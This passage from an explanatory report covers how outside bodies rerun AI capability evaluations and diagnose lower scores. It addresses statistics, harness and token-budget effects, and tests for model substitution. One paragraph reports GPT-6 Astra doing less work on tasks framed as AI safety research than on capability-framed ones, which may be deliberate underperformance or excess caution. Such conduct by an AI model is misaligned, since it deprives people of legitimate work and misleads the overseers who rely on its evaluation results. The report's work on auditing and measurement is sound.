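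### When the original is too noisy

So far we have assumed that both sides make the same number of attempts. In practice, the developer finishes its test before the outside body begins, so extra attempts by the outside body can reduce only its own share of the noise.

If the developer made one attempt per task, the standard error of its score from run-to-run variation alone is 4.7 points for the easy-and-hard mix and 7.9 points if all rates are 50%. Both figures exceed 3.4, so the outside body cannot reach an 80% chance of a match within 10 points, however many attempts it makes. With unlimited attempts, it would find a match at most 36% of the time for the easy-and-hard mix. If all rates are 50%, it could never find one, because the 90% interval would extend 13 points to either side of the observed gap.

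| Developer's attempts per task | Outside body's attempts, 25 tasks at 90% and 15 at 10% | Outside body's attempts, all tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 53 | impossible |
| 3 | 6 | impossible |
| 4 | 4 | impossible |
| 6 | 3 | 50 |
| 8 | 3 | 17 |
| 11 | 3 | 11 |

The table shows that a few extra attempts by the developer can greatly reduce the number the outside body needs. For the easy-and-hard mix, if the developer makes a third attempt at each task, it makes 40 more attempts in total and the outside body needs 1,880 fewer, or 47 fewer per task.

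Developers should therefore have to repeat their tests enough times for someone else to check the results. A simple rule would cap the standard error that run-to-run variation adds to the reported pass@1 at 2.4 points. Two scores that meet this limit have a combined standard error of at most 3.4 points. A single run may be enough for a test with hundreds of tasks, as it would have been for every coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on 500 problems. A test with 40 tasks would need between 4 and 11 attempts per task. This is a reasonable demand, since OpenAI and Anthropic already make ten or more attempts per task in some of their hacking tests.

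The developer should record the counts for every task and keep the exact version of the model and a working copy of the harness. If the original result proves too noisy, the developer can make more attempts under the same conditions. AMD does something similar for its MLPerf results. It publishes a software container and a script that let anyone with the right hardware launch ten training runs by changing one setting.

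Without extra attempts, the outside body can't establish a match, and it should say so before it starts. It can still rescore the developer's stored transcripts or look for a discrepancy large enough to distinguish from noise.

### Run counts measured in 2026

Most published estimates of how many attempts a comparison needs are for detecting a difference, but they can be used for showing a match if the number of attempts is increased by about 9%. Detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 10/2.80 points, while showing a match within 10 points with the same power requires at most 10/2.93 points.

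*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that automatically improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts, stored skills or harness. In nine earlier papers on such methods, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a margin of that size would take about 5 runs per method on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. Detecting a margin of 1.2 points, the lower quartile, would take 181 runs per method on Terminal-Bench.

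Those counts can't be applied directly to a rerun, because each run of a method also produces a different agent. Zeng and colleagues separately measured how much the score varies when the agent stays fixed, and found standard deviations of 1.0 to 4.5 points. By their formula, detecting a 3.4-point difference between two evaluations of a fixed agent would take 2 to 28 runs on each side. A single minimum number of runs would therefore be too high for some benchmarks and too low for others.

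Individual tasks can be even noisier. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored the resulting programs. A typical combination's scores varied more from run to run than the average scores varied across the six combinations. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and resolving the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

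*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives weak support for its conclusion that ten runs stabilise a model's safety score to within about one point. The researchers scored language models on eight Norwegian scenarios, with ten runs per configuration. For the models with intact safety training, the typical distance from the ten-run average fell from 8.3 points for one run to 0.9 for the average of nine. But the nine runs are part of the ten, so leaving one run out moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, and a ninth of 8.3 is 0.9. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two separate ten-run averages would typically differ by about 4 points. An outside body that adopted a one-point tolerance because of this result would probably find discrepancies in most reruns.

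### Tolerances in one direction

The ecodesign limits and MLPerf's accuracy targets both work in one direction. A regulator might want the same for dangerous capabilities, where a rerun that scores above the original suggests that the developer understated a danger. The rerun would then test whether the true score is less than 10 points above the reported one. This requires only one of the two tests in an equivalence test, so the standard error can be as large as 4.0 points. Three attempts per task on each side would be enough for the easy-and-hard mix, and eight would be enough if all rates are 50%. If the developer made only one attempt per task, the standard error would still be too large, at 4.7 points or more.

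The drawback of a purely one-sided rule is that it would let a badly run test confirm any developer's score. The outside body's 45% would pass easily, because the 90% interval puts the true score at least 4 points below the developer's. But a score that low may mean that the outside body didn't get the model to perform as well as it can, in which case the rerun offers little reassurance.

Unequal tolerances are a better compromise. The outside body might accept a true score up to 5 points above or 10 points below the original, and declare a match if the whole interval lies between those limits. The narrower tolerance should then determine the number of attempts.

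### Why the rule has to come first

In the running example, the 90% interval is a drop of about 4 to 26 points. Someone who chose the tolerance after seeing that interval could pick 27 points and announce a match, or pick 3 points and announce a discrepancy, without making a calculation error in either case.

Adding attempts until the result looks right has a similar effect. Suppose an outside body tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of attempts and stops as soon as the test is significant. If nothing has changed, it will wrongly report a difference about 14% of the time. The ecodesign procedure permits more testing after a failure, but it prescribes exactly three more units and how to judge them. Gautam and colleagues treat the number of reruns as part of the measuring instrument, along with the scenarios and the grader, so a tester who changes that number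 has made a different measurement.

Before the first attempt, the outside body should write down the metric, the tolerance in each direction, the number of attempts and the method for calculating the standard error. It also needs rules for crashed attempts and for any second round of testing. It should send a dated copy to the developer, and to the regulator if the regulator isn't doing the testing itself. If the outside body later has a good reason to depart from the plan, it can report the planned analysis next to the revised one.

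Neither the developer nor a contractor it pays should choose the tolerance, because both have an interest in a match. ECOS calls the level of the ecodesign tolerances a political decision, and the tolerance for a rerun is one too. A public authority has to decide whether a 10-point error is acceptable, and statisticians can then calculate how many attempts that tolerance requires.

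## Lower because the rerun got less out of the model

Suppose both parties now make 12 attempts at each of the 40 hacking tasks, and the scores are still 60% and 45%. For the easy-and-hard mix of tasks, the 90% interval for the drop is about 12 to 18 points. The whole interval is beyond the 10-point tolerance, so the verdict is a discrepancy, and chance no longer explains the gap. The outside body may have tested a different model, or the original score may have been too high. But the outside body should check its own work first, because the developer knows which prompts and tools suit its model, and the outside body may have had only 20 business days to learn this.

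### What a weaker setup costs

Much of a gap can come from the agent scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and returns their results. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real software projects, Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A 15-point change is as large as the whole gap in the running example.

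A scaffold can also lose information between steps. Reasoning models write out their thinking before each action, and some perform much worse if the harness doesn't show them that thinking again at the next step. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, reported that its model M2 scored 87 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, when the harness kept earlier reasoning and 64 when it didn't. Without the earlier reasoning, M2 also lost 12.6 points on a web-search test and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface can't send the reasoning back, so a tester who chooses it may lose the 23 points on τ²-bench without seeing an error message. These figures come from a MiniMax post that recommends the company's own interface. MiniMax expects the damage to be worst in long chains of tool use, which doesn't fit well with the small loss on SWE-bench Verified.

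Prompts matter less on simple tests, but the choice of prompt can still lower a score by several points. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, used a prompt from the developer for three mathematics benchmarks. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower. The prompt contains only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, with no mathematical advice.

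The computer the agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six setups for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks but different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setup, which shut down the agent's container (its isolated working environment) as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured this. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which an outside body usually can't do, so slow responses are more likely to lower the rerun's score than the original's.

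Finally, the harness limits how many tokens an attempt can use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with much larger budgets than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gain from the largest usual budget to the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tried (tokens) | Average gain |
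|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets can already be large. The loss is much greater at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Hacking tasks continue to benefit above 10 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No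 model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, with less than 30 million tokens.

A more forgiving submission rule can also account for part of what looks like a better model. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers after the first and counted an attempt as successful if any answer was right, which amounts to pass@k within a single attempt. Scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points with feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without it. If the developer's practice server rejects wrong strings and lets the model continue, a rerun that stops at the first wrong string is a harder test.

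Even two token budgets may not be comparable. McFadyen and colleagues count every token the model reads or writes. CAISI uses "weighted tokens", which count output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Suppose an agent calls the model 100 times and its transcript grows by 1,000 tokens per call, half of them written by the model. Because the model rereads the transcript at every call, the first method counts about 5 million tokens, while CAISI's counts about 170,000. A budget of 500,000 would stop this agent after about 31 calls under the first method but let it finish all 100 under CAISI's.

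### Testing the setup on a known benchmark

An anchor test is a rerun of a well-known benchmark with an accepted score. If a model does clearly worse than its accepted score in the outside body's setup, something in the setup is probably holding it back. The International Network advises testers to compare a small exploratory set of results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large differences.

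CAISI used an anchor test when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out configuration errors. For GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on both GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, because it was running a version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely and wanted to verify that this didn't significantly reduce performance.

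CAISI did not specify in either case how close the scores had to be. V4 Pro solved 90% of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. If each side had run them once, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 3 points, so a fault that lowered the model's score by 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The anchor is better at catching serious faults, such as a length limit that cuts off many answers.

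Even a close match on a question-and-answer anchor is weak evidence that an agentic test was set up correctly. For each GPQA Diamond question, the harness sends one prompt and receives one answer, so the model has no tools to misuse, no container that can run out of memory and no earlier reasoning to lose. A setup with the fault that lowered M2's τ²-bench score by 23 points would still pass this anchor.

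In the same CAISI evaluation, V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI noted that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It considers differences in system prompt, scaffolding and token budget the likely reasons, but reports no experiment to separate their effects. CAISI used a ReAct agent, a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per task. CAISI repeated the note in July with the GLM-5.2 results, so the successful GPQA anchor evidently hadn't resolved the discrepancy on SWE-bench Verified.

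The low scores matter less for CAISI's main purpose, comparing models, because it gives every model the same scaffold and budget. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a tight budget may still lower the newest models' scores the most. For the same reason, an outside body that checks its setup only with last year's model could miss that the budget is too small for this year's.

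The remedy is a second anchor that uses tools. Anthropic discovered its infrastructure problem this way. Its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and when its engineers investigated, they found that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. CAISI has also moved towards matching agentic setups, and for its July tests on ExploitBench it tuned its scaffold to closely resemble the public version.

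The accepted score has to come from the same version of the benchmark as the rerun. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, changes the memory and processor limits, and drops eight tasks from version 3.0, so an older score is no longer a valid comparison. Its maintainers now raise the first digit of the version number whenever a change requires testers to rerun the benchmark.

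If the agentic anchor is low but the question-and-answer anchor is normal, the fault is probably in the scaffold, the budget or the container. If both are low, a wrong setting or a faulty connection to the model is more likely. If both are normal, weak elicitation is less likely but still possible, because the hacking tasks may take far longer than any task in the anchors.

### Reading the failed attempts

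In the rerun, the model failed in 264 of 480 attempts. The outside body should read a good sample of the transcripts from failed attempts and sort them by cause. If the model had working tools and plenty of tokens left but followed a wrong idea to the end, the failure is evidence about the model. Weak elicitation is the better explanation if the container shut down, the harness cut off a long answer, the model misunderstood how to call a tool, or it kept repeating work because it couldn't see its earlier reasoning.

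The International Network suggests searching large numbers of transcripts automatically, such as by matching typical refusal phrases or having a language model look for particular behaviours. Testers should check the language model's findings against human judgements on a sample. If the developer shares its transcripts, the most informative are those for tasks that its setup solved and the rerun didn't.

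Refusals can lower scores in hacking tests because a model that refuses to attack a practice server scores zero on the task, whatever its ability. For its capability tests of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, CAISI used versions without system-level safeguards (the filters that surround a model) but left the models' own trained refusals in place. If the outside body used the public version and the developer didn't, a large number of blocked attempts could explain the gap.

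The number of errors is a poor guide to how much they lower the score. When Anthropic raised the resource limit to three times the recommended level, container errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. When Anthropic then removed the limit, errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. Tight limits can therefore make attempts fail even without causing an error.

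The only reliable way to measure the loss is to fix the fault and run the attempts again. The outside body's plan should already specify which errors justify a repeat, because repeating whichever failures look unlucky would give the model extra chances and raise the score even if the setup had worked properly. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, reran every attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes.

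### Raising the budget until the score levels off

If many attempts ended at the token limit, the next step is to raise it. Testing several limits doesn't require a separate run for each. McFadyen and colleagues ran every attempt with a large limit and recorded the number of tokens at which it first succeeded, which let them calculate the score for any smaller limit.

They describe a score as close to level if it is growing by less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. With y(T) as the score at the largest budget T, the growth rate is

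[y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Suppose the rerun scored 41% at 5 million tokens and 45% at 10 million. That is a gain of 4 points per doubling, or about 13 points per tenfold increase. The 45% is then a lower bound, and weak elicitation becomes the leading explanation for the lower score. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, so 100 million tokens might bring this model to about 58%, close to the developer's score.

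The criterion is strict. Growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. One success in 480 attempts adds about 0.2 points, so the score counts as level only if at most one attempt succeeded in the second half of the budget.

Looking at which tasks the rerun lost can also help. According to AISI, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, so a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. If the lost tasks are mostly long, the budget is a likely cause. If they are a mix of short and long, something else is probably wrong.

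If the score levels off at 45%, more tokens won't close the gap, but other limits may still be responsible. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on steps or time can produce a false plateau. A harness that lets the transcript outgrow what the model can read at once can do the same. They avoided this by replacing earlier steps with a summary when the transcript passed 130,000 tokens.

The outside body should also compare the two scores at the developer's budget. If the developer reached 60% with 1 million tokens and the rerun needed 10 million to reach the same score, the outside body's setup is much less efficient. However, the developer's budget may be unknown. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, which found that well-known agent benchmark papers disclosed almost nothing about the cost of running the models and never fully specified the environment.

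A government institute can afford large token budgets. In tests it published in March 2026, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, all 480 attempts would cost $4,800, though a more expensive model or longer tasks could raise the cost considerably.

### Running the developer's own harness

The most direct check is to run the developer's harness with the same access to the model. If the score returns to about 60%, the outside body's own harness was getting less out of the model, unless the developer's harness gives credit where it shouldn't. If the score stays near 45%, the harness software isn't the cause, and the next things to check are the machines, the model itself and the original result. Because Anthropic's 6-point difference arose with an identical harness, the developer should also provide its memory and processor limits, including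 the guaranteed amount and the point at which the container shuts down.

If the model scores higher with the developer's harness, the outside body can find out why by swapping one part at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the handling of earlier reasoning. Each comparison needs as many attempts as any other rerun.

Without the developer's harness, the outside body has to improve its own. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompts encouraging the model to break down a task, access to a command line, and several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. It also recommends a pilot study and a proper baseline. AISI's researchers report failed experiments as well as successful ones.

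The main danger is tuning the harness to the particular tasks. The International Network advises testers to explore with two to five tasks, adjust the setup on 70–80% of the full set, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final measurement. With 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12. With ten tasks of the easy-and-hard mix, each side would need 16 attempts per task instead of 4 to show a match within 10 points. Tuning on other hacking problems, such as public puzzles, is better because it keeps all 40 tasks for the comparison. The outside body should stop tuning when further changes no longer help on the tuning tasks, or after a number of changes fixed in advance. If it stopped as soon as it reached 60%, it would be using the developer's answer to produce its own.

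### If only the developer's harness reaches the score

Suppose the model gets 60% with the developer's private harness and 45% with every other harness. A critic could fairly object that nobody has independently reproduced the 60%. Rerunning the developer's software would repeat any mistake in it. Epoch AI also warns that customising a harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting the harness until the score on that test goes up. If the developer knows that several of the 40 servers have weak passwords and its prompt tells the model to try passwords first, part of the 60% comes from the developer's knowledge. Outsiders who aren't allowed to see the harness can't tell whether this has happened.

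The reply is that for dangerous capabilities, the score from the best elicitation is the relevant one. AISI argues that testers have to measure the most a model can do, because skilled attackers can also improve prompts and add tools. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A capability threshold concerns what somebody could do with the model, so genuine break-ins with a better harness still count even if the model fails with a plain one.

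This reply is persuasive if the developer's transcripts show genuine break-ins and its harness contains no hints about the tasks. An outside body can check this only if the developer shares the transcripts and the harness. Otherwise the 60% rests on the developer's word. That word has some value, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate a result that would oblige it to add expensive safeguards, although a high hacking score can also be good advertising. The same argument wouldn't help a company that claims its coding agent is better than a competitor's, because customers need to know how well the agent will work with the tools they can use.

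The lower score is also useful when evaluating dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, while results at small budgets indicate what everyone else could do. If the outside body got 45% with a public harness and a modest budget, an attacker with little money or skill might already do nearly as well.

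## Lower because the rerun tested a different model

Suppose the outside body now uses the developer's own harness, the same kind of machines and the same token budget, and still gets a score of 45%. The setup no longer looks like the cause, so the next thing to check is the model. Developers and hosting companies can offer several systems under one model name, and a score applies only to the system that produced the answers.

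### What one model name can cover

A developer may test one checkpoint and release a later one, so a rerun on the released model can score higher or lower than the original. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step network attack, and one completed it in three of ten attempts while the other completed it in six. A hosting company may also replace the model with another. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different one with 14 billion parameters, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Together AI listed the change in its public changelog, but a tester who didn't read it would have scored the wrong model.

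Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. If the developer chose the highest level and the outside body left the default, the rerun will probably score lower, but it's hard to predict by how much. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% at high effort and 96.7% with reasoning set to none, in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping earlier reasoning. Both scores are so close to 100% that the test may hide most of the setting's effect. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model scored only 62.7% even at maximum effort, so here the harness mattered far more than the setting.

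Storing a model's numbers less precisely makes it cheaper to run and usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.79 points, and they cite research that found one 8-bit format effectively lossless. They also cite work on reasoning models in which accuracy shifted by up to 9% after changes that in theory should have had no effect. Lower precision is therefore unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, and a gap of a few points is weak evidence that the precision changed.

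Safeguards matter more for dangerous-capability evaluations than for other tests. Suppose the developer tested its model with the safety classifiers (the filters around the model) switched off, but the outside body tests the public version, which has them on. The classifiers block 120 of the outside body's 480 attempts at random. If the model succeeds 60% of the time without classifiers, 72 of the blocked attempts would have succeeded, so the score falls from 60% to 45%.

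A model may also do less work without openly refusing. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝GPT-6 Astra“隐蔽性表现不佳* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Astra's gap remained after OpenAI excluded attempts with explicit refusals, but shrank considerably once it also excluded attempts with any ethical concern in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI thinks excessive caution may be the simplest explanation, but it isn't certain. If hacking tasks have a similar effect, an outside body could lower the score just by mentioning a government safety test in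 the files on its practice server.

### The o3 score on FrontierMath

The best-known gap of this kind is between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for the model o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. In a December 2024 livestream, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model then on offer solved less than 2% of the problems, but that OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the exact figure as 25.2%. Epoch tested the released model and got a score of about 10%, which it published on 18 April 2025, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports.

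Epoch offered three possible explanations, which gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, it might have allowed more computation, or it might have used different problems. An older version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch used 290 from a newer version. (The newer version had 300, and these were the ones that Epoch kept private, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).)

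ARC Prize had tested o3 before its release, and soon confirmed that the model had changed. It wrote that the public o3 "is a different model tuned for chat/product use" and that every compute tier on sale was smaller than the version it had tested. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports that OpenAI also said o3 was "tuned for speed". The evidence that the December score used more computation is nearly as good, since Chen had said so himself. ARC Prize's remark is about the version it tested, which may not be the one OpenAI ran on FrontierMath. The scaffold and the problem set may also have contributed to the gap, though neither statement confirms this.

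The change in the problem set can't explain the whole gap if the newer version contains all the older problems. A system that scored 25.2% on 180 problems solved about 45. Even if it had failed every added problem, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, which is well above 10%. Chance isn't a plausible explanation either, because the formula for two unrelated sets of problems gives a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the gap is about four times that.

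Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. That could be a reason to doubt the original score, but the change of model is enough to make a lower rerun score unsurprising. Both scores could be correct for the systems tested.

An outside organization in Epoch's position should ask for the model version behind the original score. If the developer no longer has that version or won't share it, the developer can instead run the released version in the harness used for the original score. If that also gives about 10%, the difference between the versions explains the gap.

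### The same open-weight model from different providers

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so a tester can often choose among several companies that serve it. Epoch AI ran popular open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. Every model's scores differed between providers, though by varying amounts.

Faults in the service caused much of the trouble. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers before the model had reached its length limit, and others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. Several rejected requests because too many arrived at once. Epoch tried each failed request up to three times and then scored it as a wrong answer, which lowered those providers' scores substantially. Under this rule, a model that would otherwise score 80% gets 72% if 10% of its requests fail every attempt. Epoch used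 the rule to compare providers. For its public benchmark results, Epoch normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score.

When Epoch ran gpt-oss 120B through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, the reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon Bedrock correctly. This produced no error, but the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A tester can check for this by running a few hard questions at the lowest and highest settings and comparing the number of tokens used.

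Epoch also found that providers served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. This is a problem for regulators, who will usually want to test a model soon after its release. The developer's own service is the natural reference, but Epoch notes that it often has weaker data-security guarantees, so an outside body may not want to send secret hacking tasks through it. The outside body can avoid both problems by running the published weights on its own servers, if it configures them correctly.

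Unofficial resellers are much riskier, and an outside body should never use one for a rerun. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of these services, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on the medical benchmark MedQA through the official interface, but about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores through the resellers were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the official ones, and some were nearly double.

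### Comparing two endpoints by their outputs

An outside body with access to the weights can check that it tested the same model by comparing a checksum of the files with one from the developer. If it has only an endpoint, an address to which it sends prompts for a particular model, it has to work from the outputs. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the answers identified at most a model's family and developer, and that a hidden instruction could make a model identify itself as a different one.

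Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a two-sample test. It asks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source, and it works as follows:

1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the endpoint under test, with the same temperature and maximum length (here 50 tokens).
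3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the reference, for pairs within the tested endpoint, and for pairs with one answer from each. Add the two within-endpoint averages and subtract twice the cross-endpoint average. If the averages are 12, 14 and 11, the result is 12 + 14 − 22, or 4.
5. Get the p-value from a permutation test, mixing all the answers and splitting them at random into two new groups perhaps 1,000 times.

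If both endpoints serve the same model, answers from different endpoints are as similar, on average, as answers from the same endpoint, so the result should be close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected lower precision and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit numbers. It nearly always detected a switch to another model, except within the Llama family, where it detected only about three quarters of switches. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

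For a proprietary model, the outside body needs reference answers from the system that the developer tested. The stored transcripts may contain enough of them. In the running example, the developer made 12 attempts at each of 40 tasks, so it has 12 opening messages per task, all written before the practice server returned anything. The outside body can compare these with its own 12, as long as both sides used the same prompts and settings. The comparison may have different statistical power for reasoning models, but it needs no extra runs.

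Two endpoints can produce different outputs and still solve the same number of tasks, so a significant difference between their outputs doesn't show that the change affected the score. Across pairs of endpoints, the distance between outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test.

### Where output tests fail

Cai and colleagues had less success with the same test. For smaller models at lower precision, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. A provider can also route only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise an audit's prompts and send only those to the model it claims to serve. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed prompts make it easier for providers to evade audits this way.

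Honest providers also make substitution harder to detect, because they choose temperatures, word-repetition penalties and default instructions that change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, set its alarm threshold to allow for a range of these choices. With that threshold, an adapted version of Gao's test had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The company's own method scores how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But it needs the claimed model's weights, and it never detected 10% substitution when the substitute was a previous Qwen release served from the developer's own platform with default settings.

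Other methods look for changes at a single endpoint over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens. This can detect a single step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, 34 of which were changes to open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. However, only 23% of the endpoints available through OpenRouter returned these probabilities, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

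The 2026 paper on change detection describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two words are almost tied as the first word of the output at temperature zero, the same kind of near-tie that makes repeated runs diverge. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. Using five prompts and collecting three answers to each per day, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester then can't see the first word the model generates.

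With these very sensitive tests, finding no change is more informative than finding one, because a change might be harmless. If the developer recorded a baseline during its original evaluation and the test finds no difference from it, the outside body can largely rule out new weights. The test would still miss a safety classifier that blocks hacking commands but ignores the letter "x", so the outside body should include some prompts from the evaluation itself.

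### Comparing scores across unrelated tests

A different model tends to change scores on many unrelated tests, while a harness fault tends to affect only the tests that use that harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Discarding the reasoning wouldn't have affected a question-and-answer test. The outside body can add a few cheap benchmarks in mathematics, science and tool use to its anchor tests and check which scores drop.

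| Cause | Question-and-answer tests | Tests with tools | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker checkpoint or another model | lower | lower | outputs differ from the reference |
| Less computation or reasoning effort | lower on hard questions | lower, especially on long tasks | fewer tokens per answer |
| Lower precision | little change | little change | outputs may differ slightly |
| Safety classifiers or refusals | normal on harmless subjects | lower on dangerous tasks | refusals or blocked requests |
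| Faults at the provider | lower | lower | errors, empty or cut-off answers |
| Fault in an agent harness | normal | lower in that harness | normal in another harness |

The table shows several exceptions to the pattern. Safeguards can lower the hacking score alone, which looks like a harness fault until someone reads the transcripts. Provider faults can lower every score even though the weights are correct, and so can a harness fault if the outside body runs all its tests through the same software. A developer might also have given a checkpoint extra training in hacking that barely affects its science scores. An output test might still reveal this, since Gao and colleagues found that training a model on code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles.

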